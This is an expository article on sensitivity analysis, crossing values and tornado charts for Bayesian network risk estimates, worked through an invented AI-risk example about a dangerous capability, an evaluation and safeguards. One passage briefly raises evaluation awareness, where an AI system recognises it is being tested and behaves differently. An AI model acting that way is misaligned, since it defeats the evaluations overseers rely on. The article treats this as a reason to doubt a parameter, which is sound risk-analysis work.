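# Sensitivity Analysis and Value of Information for Bayesian Network Risk Estimates

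## Bayesian networks, headline risk estimates and a worked example

A Bayesian network is a probability model drawn as a diagram. Each node is a variable that can be in one of several states. An arrow from one node to another, called an arc, means that the probabilities of the second variable may depend on the state of the first. Risk analysts use these networks for ship collisions, chemical plant accidents and damage to ecosystems, and some researchers now build them for the risks of advanced AI. A network combines perhaps dozens of probabilities, many of them expert guesses, to produce the headline estimate, which is the one probability that people act on, such as the yearly chance that an AI system contributes to serious harm.

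Sensitivity analysis is the study of how the headline estimate depends on the numbers and assumptions behind it. Value of information, a related idea from decision theory, is the gain a decision-maker can expect from learning something before deciding. Both matter most when the inputs are uncertain, as most are in AI risk.

### How a network works

Charniak (1991) explained Bayesian networks with the example of judging whether a family is out when the light is on at home but the dog is not barking. Hardly anyone could state the probability for that combination of clues, let alone for every other combination. But people can estimate simpler probabilities, such as how often the family leaves a light on when it goes out. A Bayesian network computes the probability we want from a small set of these estimates, each relating only neighbouring nodes.

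A Bayesian network has two components, a structure and a set of conditional probability tables (Darwiche, *Bayesian Networks*, 2010). The structure consists of variables and the directed arcs between them, and following the arcs never leads back to the starting variable. A variable's parents are the variables with arcs into it. Each variable has one table, which gives its probabilities for each combination of its parents' states. A single number in a table is called a parameter. Together, the structure and tables define exactly one probability distribution over all the variables, so any question about those variables has one definite answer.

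The tables could not do this without the extra information that comes from the arcs the modeller left out. Once the states of a variable's parents are known, the network treats that variable as independent of everything that is not downstream of it. Modellers add an arc from X to Y when they believe that X directly causes Y, usually without thinking about independence, so the network may contain independence assumptions that nobody has checked.

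A finding is an observed state entered into the network as evidence. Bayes' rule then updates the probabilities of the other variables, and the update can travel against the arrows as well as along them. In Darwiche's example, fire and tampering can each set off an alarm. If the alarm has gone off and somebody then sees smoke, fire becomes more likely and tampering less likely, because fire would account for the alarm. If nobody knew whether the alarm had gone off, seeing smoke would not change the probability of tampering.

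The drawback of Bayesian networks is how many numbers their conditional probability tables require. Rohmer (2020), in *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks*, points out that a yes/no variable with two yes/no parents needs four probabilities, while a three-state variable with two three-state parents needs eighteen. When data are scarce, experts have to supply many of them.

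### Why AI risk modellers use them

An insurer can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, that nobody can check a model of catastrophic AI risk this way, because the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Methods that need a long record of past disasters therefore cannot be used for this risk.

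A Bayesian network gets round this by breaking the disaster into conditions that would have to hold for it to occur. Some of those conditions leave evidence even if the disaster has never happened. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the University of California, Berkeley, lists benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), threat intelligence and expert opinion as possible inputs. An expert's estimate can be given the weight of a sample of a certain size, and field data can then raise or lower it.

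The network also separates capability from risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace its output, which must be in units of likelihood and harm. Their organisation, SaferAI, uses Bayesian networks in both *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and the cyber models of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

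The Berkeley proposal perhaps overstates the contrast between Bayesian networks and other methods. It says that Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, typically needs established historical data. But the draws can also come from expert judgment, as the workshop report says they do in SaferAI's method. Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation can be used together.

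Bayesian networks also have limits. A standard network cannot contain a feedback loop, so it is poorly suited to modelling attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. Yes/no variables cannot record partial successes. Splitting a guess into nine smaller guesses does not add evidence. Some workshop participants doubted that extra detail was useful with present data, since it can give a false sense of accuracy while leaving the results very sensitive to poorly grounded assumptions.

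### A network with four variables

The following network uses invented numbers and is small enough to work by hand. It describes an AI model that may have a dangerous capability, an evaluation meant to detect that capability, and safeguards meant to prevent harm.

| Variable | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| C: the model has a dangerous capability | none | 0.2 |
| E: an evaluation flags the model | C | 0.8 if C; 0.1 if not C |
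| S: safeguards fail | C | 0.5 if C; 0.1 if not C |
| H: serious harm occurs within a year | C, S | 0.10 if C and S; 0.01 if C and not S; 0.01 if S and not C; 0.001 if neither |

The arcs are C→E, C→S, C→H and S→H, which give the network nine parameters. Four yes/no variables have sixteen possible combinations of states, so a modeller who assumed no structure would need fifteen probabilities (the sixteenth follows because they sum to one). The network needs fewer because it omits the arcs E→S and E→H. Omitting them means assuming that the evaluation result is informative about safeguards and harm only through what it reveals about the capability.

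To get the chance of harm, start by averaging over whether the safeguards fail, separately for a model with the capability and one without:

P(H | C) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055, or 5.5%

P(H | not C) = 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0019, or 0.19%

The capability makes harm about 29 times as likely. Before anyone runs the evaluation, the chance that the model has it is 0.2, so

P(H) = 0.2 × 0.055 + 0.8 × 0.0019 = 0.01252, or 1.252%

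Now suppose that the evaluation does not flag the model. Picture 1,000 models like this one. Of the 200 with the capability, the evaluation misses 40. Of the 800 without it, 720 correctly go unflagged. That leaves 760 unflagged models, of which 40 are dangerous:

P(C | not E) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 = 0.0526, or 5.26%

The two conditional harm probabilities, 5.5% and 0.19%, stay as they were, because the evaluation bears on harm only through C. They just need new weights:

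P(H | not E) = 0.0526 × 0.055 + 0.9474 × 0.0019 = 0.00469, or 0.469%

This is the headline estimate. The finding also lowers the safeguards' chance of failing from 18% to about 12.1%, even though nobody has examined them, because a model without the capability puts less strain on them.

The term for models with the capability contributes 0.289 of the 0.469 percentage points of remaining risk, so about 62% of that risk comes from the roughly one-in-nineteen chance that the evaluation missed something.

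Finally, suppose the decision-maker has set a threshold of 1% a year, chosen by weighing the consequences of acting needlessly against those of failing to act. The estimate before the evaluation, 1.252%, is above the threshold and the headline estimate, 0.469%, is below it, so the decision depends on whether the headline estimate can be trusted.

### Three different things to doubt

A reviewer might start by questioning a parameter, such as the 0.8 probability in the table that the evaluation flags a capability that is present. Workshop participants worried about evaluation awareness, where a system can tell that it is being tested and may behave differently. A reviewer who shares that worry might put the probability well below 0.8. More evidence about how the evaluation performs, perhaps on models whose capabilities are already known, would help settle the right value.

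Someone who accepts all nine parameters can also still be uncertain about the state of a variable, such as C, which is whether the model in question has the dangerous capability. After an unflagged evaluation, there is a 5.26% chance that it does. The yearly chance of harm is 5.5% if the model has the capability and 0.19% if it doesn't. The headline estimate is a weighted average of these two figures, so it is not the right figure for either case. Resolving this uncertainty requires examining this particular model more closely, because a study of evaluations in general would not show whether it has the capability.

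These doubts are easy to confuse because the table lists 0.2 next to C. That number is a parameter, something like the share of comparable models that have the capability. Even if it were exactly right, we still wouldn't know whether this model has the capability.

The arcs also need scrutiny. C→S represents the assumption that safeguards fail more often when the capability is present (0.5 against 0.1), which may be based on a known mechanism or only on someone's sense that it is plausible. Missing arcs need the same scrutiny. The network has no arc from E to S, which implies that a developer whose model is flagged does nothing to strengthen the safeguards. That would be strange behaviour. Adjusting numbers in the existing tables cannot fix this, because the table for S does not include the evaluation result.

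The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes a similar distinction in its guidance on risk assessment. It separates the randomness of events from gaps in the analyst's knowledge, and divides those gaps into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Doubts about arcs are a form of model uncertainty. Completeness uncertainty covers whatever the modeller left out. The example, for instance, has no variable for someone stealing the model and running it without safeguards, and no amount of work on the nine parameters will reveal that omission.

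A reader cannot see any of this from the headline estimate of 0.469% alone. A second network with the same four variables, but with all four harm probabilities equal to 0.469%, would have the same headline estimate. In that network, the estimate would not depend on the quality of the evaluation, and neither learning the true state of C nor deleting every arc would change it. In the original network, learning C would change the estimate to 5.5% or 0.19%.

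### Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty analysis

Two kinds of calculation help explain the headline estimate, and people often confuse them. Sensitivity analysis, in the sense most common for Bayesian networks, shows how the output changes when an input changes. If P(C) rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the other inputs stay fixed, the chance that an unflagged model has the capability rises from 5.26% to 8.70%, and the headline estimate rises from 0.469% to 0.652%. This calculation does not test whether 0.3 is a sensible value.

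Uncertainty analysis measures how widely the output varies given uncertainty about the inputs. The analyst gives each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, draws a value from each, computes the headline estimate, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting distribution of headline estimates shows, for example, how often the figure exceeds 1%. This analysis alone does not show which parameter is responsible for the spread.

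The Utrecht University course notes *Bringing Bayesian Networks into Practice* point out that an inaccurate parameter does not necessarily make the output fragile. In the example, if the chance of harm when the capability is present but the safeguards hold is really 0.02, double the value in the table, the headline estimate rises only from 0.469% to 0.496%.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) complain in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that most scientists conflate the two terms, and that economists commonly write "sensitivity analysis" when they mean uncertainty analysis. Their definition of sensitivity analysis is narrower than the Utrecht one, which needs no distributions. They define it as dividing the uncertainty in the output among the inputs responsible for it, so ideally an uncertainty analysis comes first.

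A parameter with a steep effect on the headline estimate can add almost nothing to its spread if the parameter's value is known precisely, while one with a gentle effect can dominate the spread if its value is very uncertain. A modeller who reports only that "a sensitivity analysis was performed" has not told the reviewer whether it measured each parameter's effect on the estimate or its contribution to the spread.

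## How the estimate responds to one probability

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one parameter, keeps every other number in the network fixed and recomputes the headline estimate. *The diameter of a stochastic matrix* (2024) notes that most analyses of Bayesian networks change only one parameter, because deriving the effect of several at once takes far more computation. The estimate always follows one of two simple curves, and a few constants describe the whole curve, so an analyst doesn't need to try 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on.

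### A straight line or a ratio of two lines

The probability x that the evaluation flags a model with the dangerous capability is 0.8 in the table. The headline estimate is the probability that a model both goes unflagged and causes harm, divided by the probability that it goes unflagged.

There are two ways to go unflagged. The model has the capability and the evaluation misses it, with probability 0.2 × (1 − x), or the model lacks the capability and the evaluation correctly passes it, with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The yearly chance of harm is 0.055 in the first case and 0.0019 in the second, so

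P(H and not E) = 0.2(1 − x) × 0.055 + 0.72 × 0.0019 = 0.012368 − 0.011x

P(not E) = 0.2(1 − x) + 0.72 = 0.92 − 0.2x

headline estimate = (0.012368 − 0.011x) / (0.92 − 0.2x)

Setting x = 0.8 gives 0.469%, as before. At x = 1 the evaluation never misses a dangerous model, and the estimate falls to 0.19%, the figure for a model without the capability. At x = 0.1 the evaluation flags dangerous and harmless models equally often, so the absence of a flag provides no information and the estimate returns to 1.252%.

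A formula like this, which gives the headline estimate as a function of one parameter x with the rest held fixed, is called a sensitivity function. In every network, the probability of any full combination of states is a product of one entry from each table, so a given parameter appears in that product at most once. Adding up combinations therefore gives a straight line. If there are no findings, the headline estimate is one such sum. With a finding, it is one sum divided by another, (α + βx) / (γ + δx), which is a piece of a hyperbola. Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2000) give the proof in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*.

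A finding does not bend every curve. Coupé and van der Gaag (1998), in *Practicable Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Belief Networks*, show that the function stays straight if nobody has observed the parameter's variable or anything downstream of it. In the example this holds for S and H, so six of the nine parameters give straight lines. Writing h for the chance of harm when the capability is present and the safeguards fail,

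headline estimate = 0.00206 + 0.0263h

The slope, 0.0263, is simply the chance that an unflagged model has the capability and that its safeguards fail (0.0526 × 0.5). The parameters of C and E behave differently, because they affect how much reassurance an unflagged result should give. Writing c for the chance that the model has the capability,

headline estimate = (0.00171 + 0.00929c) / (0.9 − 0.7c)

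Before the evaluation, the same parameter gives a straight line, 0.0019 + 0.0531c.

### What moves with the parameter, and which parameters cannot matter

Changing one probability in a distribution means changing at least one other, because they must sum to one. For a yes/no variable the adjustment is automatic. If c rises to 0.3, the probability that the capability is absent falls to 0.7. With three or more states, the analyst has to decide how to adjust the other probabilities. The usual rule is proportional co-variation, which keeps the ratios between them fixed. Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, give the example of three probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first rises to 0.8, the other two fall to 0.15 and 0.05.

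The ratio formula for variables with several states assumes proportional co-variation, which is only a convention. Suppose a variable records harm as none, minor, major or catastrophic, and an expert decides that "major" deserves a higher probability. The expert may mean that some outcomes listed as catastrophic would really be major. Proportional co-variation would take most of the probability from "none", if that is the largest entry, and the expected harm would go up when the expert meant it to go down.

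Some parameters have no effect on the output. For example, before anyone runs the evaluation, the two numbers in E's table don't affect the chance of harm. Coupé and van der Gaag show how to find such parameters from the diagram alone. Their example is ALARM, a medical network with 37 variables, and the output is the probability that the heart's left ventricle fails. With no findings, only the tables of two variables could affect this output. With five variables observed, the tables of 17 could, and observing a sixth reduced the number to ten. A list of irrelevant parameters is therefore valid only for a particular set of findings.

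Findings also rule out whole rows of a table. If investigators established that the model in the example has the capability, the estimate would no longer depend on the rows for models without it, on P(C), or on the evaluation's error rates. It would depend on only three of the nine parameters.

Occasionally the diagram determines whether raising a probability raises or lowers the output, whatever the other numbers are. *Exploiting Bayesian Network Sensitivity Functions for Inference in Credal Networks* (Bolt, De Bock and Renooij, 2016) gives conditions for this. They hold when the output is the chance that an unflagged model has the capability, so raising c must raise that chance. The chance of harm does not meet them, because a better evaluation lowers the headline estimate only if the tables make harm more likely when the capability is present, as they do here.

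### The slope at the current value

Laskey (1993), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Probability Assessments in Bayesian Networks*, showed how to calculate the slope of the output with respect to each parameter, and proposed using the slopes to decide which parameters experts should spend more time on. The sensitivity value is the size of that slope at the parameter's current value. For c it is 0.0165, so raising c by one percentage point adds about 0.0165 percentage points to the headline estimate.

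Sensitivity values are reliable only for small changes. The estimate reaches 1% at c = 0.448, whereas extending the slope from c = 0.2 would put that point at about c = 0.52. The difference arises because the curve steepens as c rises.

The error can be much worse. Van der Gaag and Renooij (2001), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, studied a network for staging cancer of the oesophagus, with 42 variables and 932 parameters. One parameter, which experts had put at 0.07, was the chance that an ultrasound scan of the neck appears to show metastases when there are none. For one patient, its sensitivity value was an unremarkable 0.53, but it would have been 4.74 if the experts had said 0.02 and 0.07 if they had said 0.20. The curve bends sharply at about 0.05, and the experts' figure happened to lie just on the flat side of this "shoulder".

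Van der Gaag and Renooij therefore recommend investigating any parameter whose sensitivity value is above 1 and any parameter close to the shoulder, which they define as the point where the slope is 1. This rule may work well for diagnosis, where the probabilities of interest are often moderate, but it works badly for rare harms. All nine parameters in the example have sensitivity values below 1, including several that could push the headline estimate over the threshold.

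### Crossing values

A decision-maker with a threshold can ask a more useful question: how wrong would this number have to be before the decision changed? To find out, set the sensitivity function equal to the threshold and solve. For c and a threshold of 1%,

0.00171 + 0.00929c = 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.7c)

which gives c = 0.448. This is the crossing value. The same calculation works for the other parameters.

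| Parameter | Current value | Sensitivity value | Crossing value for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2 | 0.0165 | 0.448 |
| E if C | 0.8 | 0.0132 | 0.352 |
| E if not C | 0.1 | 0.0029 | 0.722 |
| S if C | 0.5 | 0.0047 | none |
| S if not C | 0.1 | 0.0085 | 0.722 |
| H if C and S | 0.10 | 0.0263 | 0.302 |
| H if C and not S | 0.01 | 0.0263 | 0.212 |
| H if S and not C | 0.01 | 0.0947 | 0.066 |
| H if neither | 0.001 | 0.853 | 0.0072 |

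The chance that safeguards fail on a dangerous model has no crossing value. Even if they always failed, the headline estimate would be 0.706%, because only one in nineteen unflagged models has the capability. Two people who disagree about how well the safeguards work on dangerous models don't need to resolve that disagreement to make this decision, as long as they accept the other eight numbers.

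Calculating a crossing value requires only the network and the threshold, not a plausible range for the parameter. A swing depends on the low and high values chosen, so a modeller who is overconfident about a parameter will choose a narrow range and get a small swing. Once the crossing value is known, someone has to judge whether it is plausible, but that person need not be the modeller. For example, a reviewer who worries that AI systems behave differently under test can use the crossing value of 0.352 to ask whether the evaluation might miss about 65% of dangerous models, rather than the 20% assumed in the table.

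Chan and Darwiche describe a program called SamIam that does this for any constraint on the output. They tried it on the fire alarm network, with smoke visible but no report of people leaving the building. The network gave fire a probability of 0.25, and they thought it should be at least 0.5. SamIam found five parameters that could each achieve this alone. One was the prior probability of tampering, which would have had to rise from 0.02 to 0.80. They dismissed that and two other changes as unreasonable, which left either a higher prior probability of fire or a lower chance of smoke without fire.

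Sometimes the crossing value is very close to the parameter's current estimate. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (Charitos and van der Gaag, 2006) describes a patient in intensive care who might have pneumonia. The doctor would withhold treatment if the probability of pneumonia was below 0.12, start antibiotics if it was above 0.64, and order more tests if it was in between. The network's estimate was 0.134. One of its parameters, the chance that a patient with pneumonia has a raised white blood cell count, was set at 0.7. If the true value was below 0.676, the doctor should not have ordered the tests, and it is hard to believe that anyone could estimate this parameter to within 0.024.

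In an ordinary Bayesian network, each curve only rises or only falls, so a parameter has at most one crossing value for a given threshold. Charitos and van der Gaag point out that this may not hold in a dynamic network, which repeats the same tables at each time step. A parameter then enters the calculation many times, so the curve can rise and then fall, and the decision can change more than once. A risk model that reuses one table for each of ten years could have this problem.

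Crossing values also depend on the threshold. If the decision-maker had chosen 0.5% instead of 1%, the crossing value for c would be 0.218, barely above the current 0.2. Each crossing value is also calculated as if the other parameters were correct, so several smaller errors together could move the estimate across the threshold even if no single parameter reaches its crossing value.

### Computing the curves for a large network

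Multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number doesn't change its value, so each curve has at most three independent constants. Running the network with three different values of a parameter is enough to find them, and two runs are enough for a straight line. This takes far fewer runs than brute force, but the number still grows with the number of parameters. Kjærulff and van der Gaag used data from real patients to count the parameters that could affect the output in three medical networks. In the largest, with 1,003 variables, the average was 16,313, which they thought was somewhat of an overestimate. Three runs for each parameter would total nearly 49,000.

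Their own method uses a junction tree, a standard structure for computing with Bayesian networks. It groups the variables into overlapping clusters and passes summaries between them, first inward to one cluster and then outward again. Every variable shares at least one cluster with all its parents. After the passes, simple arithmetic on that cluster gives the constants for the variable's table. One inward pass and one or two outward passes are enough to give the curves for every parameter in the network.

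A newer method, presented by Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2022) in *You Only Derive Once (YODO)*, uses automatic differentiation, a technique also used to train neural networks. The computer calculates a probability once, recording each step, then works backwards through the steps to get the slope with respect to every parameter at the same time. A correction accounts for co-variation. Because the numerator and denominator of a sensitivity function are both straight lines, a value and a slope are enough to determine each one.

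In the example, P(H and not E) is 0.003568 at c = 0.2 and its slope with respect to c is 0.00929, so its value at c = 0 is 0.003568 − 0.2 × 0.00929 = 0.00171. Similarly, P(not E) is 0.76 with a slope of −0.7, so its value at c = 0 is 0.9. These two intercepts and two slopes are the four constants in the formula for c.

Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2023), in *The YODO algorithm*, timed the method on ten networks using an ordinary four-core computer. The network with the most parameters, 97,851, took 0.18 seconds. They estimate that changing each parameter slightly in turn would have taken more than two and a half hours. The slowest network took 16 seconds although it had only 19,226 parameters, so running time depends on more than the number of parameters. Computing time is not a good reason to leave out a one-way analysis for a network with a few dozen judged probabilities, like those in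 AI risk.

Analysts do not have to program any of this themselves. The GeNIe package, which *Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data* (2025) used, calculates the constants and the slope. The bnmonitor package for R draws the curves, and *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) includes examples.

### A limit that holds in any network

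Chan and Darwiche also proved a limit on how much one parameter can matter, and using it does not require the network at all. It is in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If a change to a yes/no variable's parameter multiplies or divides the parameter's odds by some factor, the odds of the output change by at most that factor. In logarithms,

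|change in log-odds of the output| ≤ |change in log-odds of the parameter|

If the output is p and the parameter is x, the slope (the sensitivity value) is at most p(1 − p) / (x(1 − x)). When both are measured in log-odds instead of probabilities, the slope is therefore at most 1. Adding up the slopes over a larger change gives the result above.

If c rises from 0.2 to 0.5, its odds rise from 0.25 to 1, a log-odds change of 1.39. The headline estimate rises from 0.469% to 1.155%, a log-odds change of 0.91, which is within the limit.

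An outsider who sees only a published headline estimate can use this limit. For an estimate of 0.469% to become 1%, its odds must rise by a factor of 2.14. A parameter that currently stands at 0.2 would therefore have to rise to at least 0.349 or fall to at most 0.105 before it could have this effect. In fact, the estimate reaches 1% only when the parameter reaches 0.448. The limit can therefore rule out errors that are too small to matter, but an error that exceeds it may still be too small.

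The limit on the slope also makes a cut-off of 1 for sensitivity values fail when the headline estimate is small. With an estimate of 0.469%, any yes/no parameter between about 0.5% and 99.5% must have a sensitivity value below 1, no matter how the network is built. An analyst using this cut-off would clear almost every parameter without learning anything about the model.

Very small parameters are different because a tiny absolute change in one can be a large change in its odds. In the fire alarm network, when people are reported leaving but there is no smoke, lowering the chance of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047 raises the probability of tampering from 0.50 to 0.65. In the example, the chance of harm when the model lacks the capability and the safeguards hold is 0.001. Raising it to 0.0072 brings the headline estimate to 1%. People are not good at distinguishing a probability of one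 in a thousand from one of seven in a thousand, and risk models contain many probabilities this small.

### Do inaccurate numbers matter much in practice?

Some researchers have argued that the exact numbers in a Bayesian network hardly matter. The main evidence comes from experiments that Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues summarise in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (1996). They added random noise to the probabilities in three networks for diagnosing diseases of the liver and bile ducts, with 42, 146 and 245 nodes. Even at the lowest of the three noise levels, the odds of a parameter were commonly wrong by a factor of ten. They tested 270 noisy networks on simulated patients whose true diseases they knew, in 291,200 runs.

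The researchers measured performance by the average probability that a network gave to the correct diagnosis. This average fell surprisingly little as the noise increased. They concluded that getting the right diseases, findings and connections into a network matters much more than getting precise numbers.

Part of their explanation is that errors can cancel out in an average. They imagine patients who have a 70% chance of a disease. One system always gives 70%, while another gives 100% half the time and 40% the other half. Both score 0.58 on their measure. But a patient whose doctor relies on the second system may get a badly wrong answer, which an average over patients will not show. Kjærulff and van der Gaag raise this objection, arguing that the effect of inaccurate parameters lies in how much the answers vary, so the experiments do not establish how sensitive the networks are.

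Van der Gaag and Renooij analysed the oesophagus network for 156 real patients and found strong sensitivities, including one sensitivity value of 6.97. The parameters that mattered differed from patient to patient, and for some patients as many as 826 of the 932 parameters had an influence. They concluded that sensitivity varies from one application to another.

Chan and Darwiche's limit helps reconcile these results. When the output is close to 0 or 1, its slope must be small for all but very extreme parameters, and with full evidence the liver networks gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.978. Less certain outputs can change more. But this kind of robustness concerns absolute changes, and even a small absolute change can matter when the output is the probability of a disaster. A rise from 0.469% to 1.155% is less than 0.7 percentage points, yet it more than doubles the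 risk and reverses the decision.

Henrion and colleagues warned against generalising from their networks, which diagnosed causes from symptoms. They thought networks that predict outcomes might be more sensitive, and most AI risk models are predictive. The liver networks also relied heavily on one standard formula for combining causes, and the noise was random, whereas experts may all be wrong in the same direction. The experiments are decent evidence that a diagnostic network can perform well on average with rough numbers, but weak evidence that a particular estimate of catastrophic risk is trustworthy.

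If only some of a network's probabilities matter, experts could concentrate on those. Coupé, Peek and colleagues tried this in 1999 with a 38-variable network for ventricular septal defect, a hole in the wall between the lower chambers of the heart. Coupé (2000) reprints the study in *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision-Theoretic Networks*. Non-experts first put together rough probabilities from statistics and textbooks. A sensitivity analysis then identified the most influential parameters for medical experts to refine. According to Kjærulff and van der Gaag, this considerably reduced the time needed to obtain the probabilities.

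The approach makes sense for AI risk, where experts' time is scarce and a network may need hundreds of judgments. Its weakness is that the rough numbers determine which parameters look influential. In the oesophagus network, a first guess of 0.20 for the scan's false-positive rate would have made that parameter look unimportant, and nobody would have checked whether it should be 0.02. It is safer to repeat the analysis after each round of refinement, and to look at each parameter's whole curve as well as its slope at the first guess.

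## Tornado charts and why rankings disagree

A network with dozens of tables has hundreds of sensitivity functions, more curves than most readers will look at. A tornado chart reduces each curve to a horizontal bar. The analyst chooses a low and a high value for one parameter, runs the network at each with everything else fixed, and draws a bar between the two headline estimates. The length of the bar is the parameter's swing. The analyst repeats this for the other parameters, stacks the bars in a funnel shape with the longest at the top and the shortest at the bottom, and draws a vertical line at the current estimate.

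Tornado charts come from decision analysis. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* contrasts them with the spiderplots that engineering economists use, which draw the curves for several inputs on the same axes. A tornado chart can summarise many inputs, while a spiderplot gives more detail about a few, and the article recommends that analysts often use both.

Businesses use the chart to decide which inputs deserve attention. According to *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008), managers should attend to the inputs with long bars and can ignore those with short ones, and the analyst picks the low and high values by "managerial judgment". Health economists are stricter about these values. The York Health Economics Consortium's *Univariate / one-way sensitivity analysis* (2016) asks for plausible extremes, preferably justified by a review of the evidence or, where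 evidence is lacking, by a clinical expert.

### A chart for the example

Suppose experts have given plausible ranges for six of the nine parameters in the example. Twelve runs of the network produce the numbers for the chart.

| Parameter | Current value | Plausible range | Headline at low end | Headline at high end | Swing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2 | 0.05–0.5 | 0.25% | 1.16% | 0.90 |
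| H if C and S | 0.10 | 0.02–0.3 | 0.26% | 0.996% | 0.74 |
| E if C | 0.8 | 0.5–0.95 | 0.84% | 0.26% | 0.57 |
| S if C | 0.5 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.33% | 0.61% | 0.28 |
| H if neither | 0.001 | 0.0002–0.003 | 0.40% | 0.64% | 0.24 |
| E if not C | 0.1 | 0.02–0.3 | 0.45% | 0.54% | 0.10 |

The low value of "E if C" gives the high end of its bar, because a better evaluation lowers the estimate. A chart therefore has to show which end of each bar comes from the low input value, usually with two colours.

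Only the bar for C crosses the 1% threshold. The bar for "H if C and S" stops at 0.996%, because the experts' range for that parameter ends at 0.3 and the risk reaches 1% at 0.302. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented harm that precisely, so it would be a mistake to conclude that only C could change the decision.

The three missing parameters also need an explanation. They may have no bars because nobody gave them ranges, but a reader may assume they hardly matter.

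### Three rankings with three winners

Swing is only one way to rank parameters. Another is the slope of the sensitivity function, and a third is elasticity, the percentage change in the headline estimate for a 1% change in the parameter:

elasticity = slope × parameter value / headline estimate

For the evaluation's detection rate, "E if C", this is −0.01324 × 0.8 / 0.004695 = −2.26. Raising the detection rate by 1%, from 0.8 to 0.808, lowers the headline estimate by about 2.26%.

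| Parameter | Slope | Elasticity | Swing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.0165 | 0.70 | **0.90** |
| H if C and S | 0.0263 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| E if C | −0.0132 | **−2.26** | 0.57 |
| S if C | 0.0047 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| H if neither | **0.853** | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| E if not C | 0.0029 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

"H if neither" ranks first by slope, at 0.85, compared with 0.03 or less for the other five parameters. About 85% of unflagged models lack the capability and have working safeguards, so adding one percentage point to the chance of harm in that situation adds 0.85 percentage points to the headline estimate. But the parameter is 0.001, so an increase of one percentage point would multiply it by eleven. Its plausible range is only 0.28 percentage points wide, so it ranks fifth by swing.

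Elasticity avoids this problem by measuring changes in proportion to the current value. But it depends on how the modeller words the parameter, even though the wording doesn't change the network or its results. A detection rate of 0.8 is a miss rate of 0.2, and a modeller could put either in the table. The elasticity of the miss rate is 0.01324 × 0.2 / 0.004695 = 0.56, a quarter the size of the detection rate's, because 1% of 0.2 is a quarter of 1% of 0.8. With this wording, C has the highest elasticity. If the modeller instead describes C by the 0.8 chance that the model lacks the capability, its elasticity becomes −2.82, which is larger in magnitude than that of the detection rate as originally worded.

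Slopes and swings keep their size under such rewording, and so do slopes measured in log-odds, the scale on which Chan and Darwiche's limit holds. On that scale, C ranks first at 0.57, followed by "H if C and S" at 0.51 and the detection rate at 0.45. This is probably the fairest comparison for an analyst who has no ranges for the parameters, although it still assumes that equal changes in log-odds are equally plausible for all of them.

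Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli suggest reporting the steepest slope that a curve reaches anywhere between 0 and 1, which puts a fourth parameter first. That parameter is the evaluation's false-alarm rate, "E if not C", with a slope of 1.06, although it is last in both the elasticity and swing columns. Its curve is that steep only where the evaluation flags nearly every harmless model, which nobody thinks it does.

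Swing is the only one of these measures that takes account of what people believe about the parameter, so it is the most useful for deciding which number to investigate. However, someone has to supply a range for every parameter. To save effort, Laskey suggested obtaining ranges only for the parameters with steep slopes, but this could leave out an important one. In the example, C has the longest bar in the chart but only the fifth-steepest slope of the nine parameters, so an analyst who asked experts about the steepest four would miss it, whereas screening by log-odds slope would have kept it.

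None of the rankings is quite right for a decision. Van der Gaag and Renooij make this point about networks that report the most likely diagnosis, where a parameter with a large slope may leave the diagnosis unchanged, while a slight shift in one with a small slope may change it. Similarly, when a decision depends on a 1% threshold, a bar gives the decision-maker a reason to change course only if it crosses 1%, whatever its length.

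### What the software plots

Tornado charts that look identical can show different things because software packages define the bars differently. GeNIe changes each table entry by the same percentage of its current value, 10% by default. It calculates the slopes with Kjærulff and van der Gaag's algorithm, as *Evaluation of the high-quality development of graduate education in mining engineering* notes. Hugin computes the constants of the sensitivity function, which an analyst can use to calculate a bar for any range. General modelling tools let the analyst choose the method. For example, Analytica's *Tornado charts* explains how to vary the inputs by a uniform percentage, between chosen percentiles or between absolute values.

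Varying every parameter by the same percentage amounts to ranking by elasticity and has the same weakness. If every parameter in the example moves by 10% in each direction, the detection rate goes from 0.72 to 0.88, which lowers the headline estimate from 0.57% to 0.36%. Moving C from 0.18 to 0.22 raises the estimate only from 0.44% to 0.50%, so the detection rate's bar is now three times as long as C's. If the detection rate were entered as a miss rate, its bar would be a quarter as long, slightly shorter than C's.

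Varying every parameter by 10% also misrepresents how uncertain each one is. It puts "H if neither" between 0.0009 and 0.0011, which is too narrow a range for the probability of an event that may never have happened. The analyst can't fix this by choosing a larger percentage for every parameter, because raising a detection rate of 0.8 by 30% gives a probability of 1.04.

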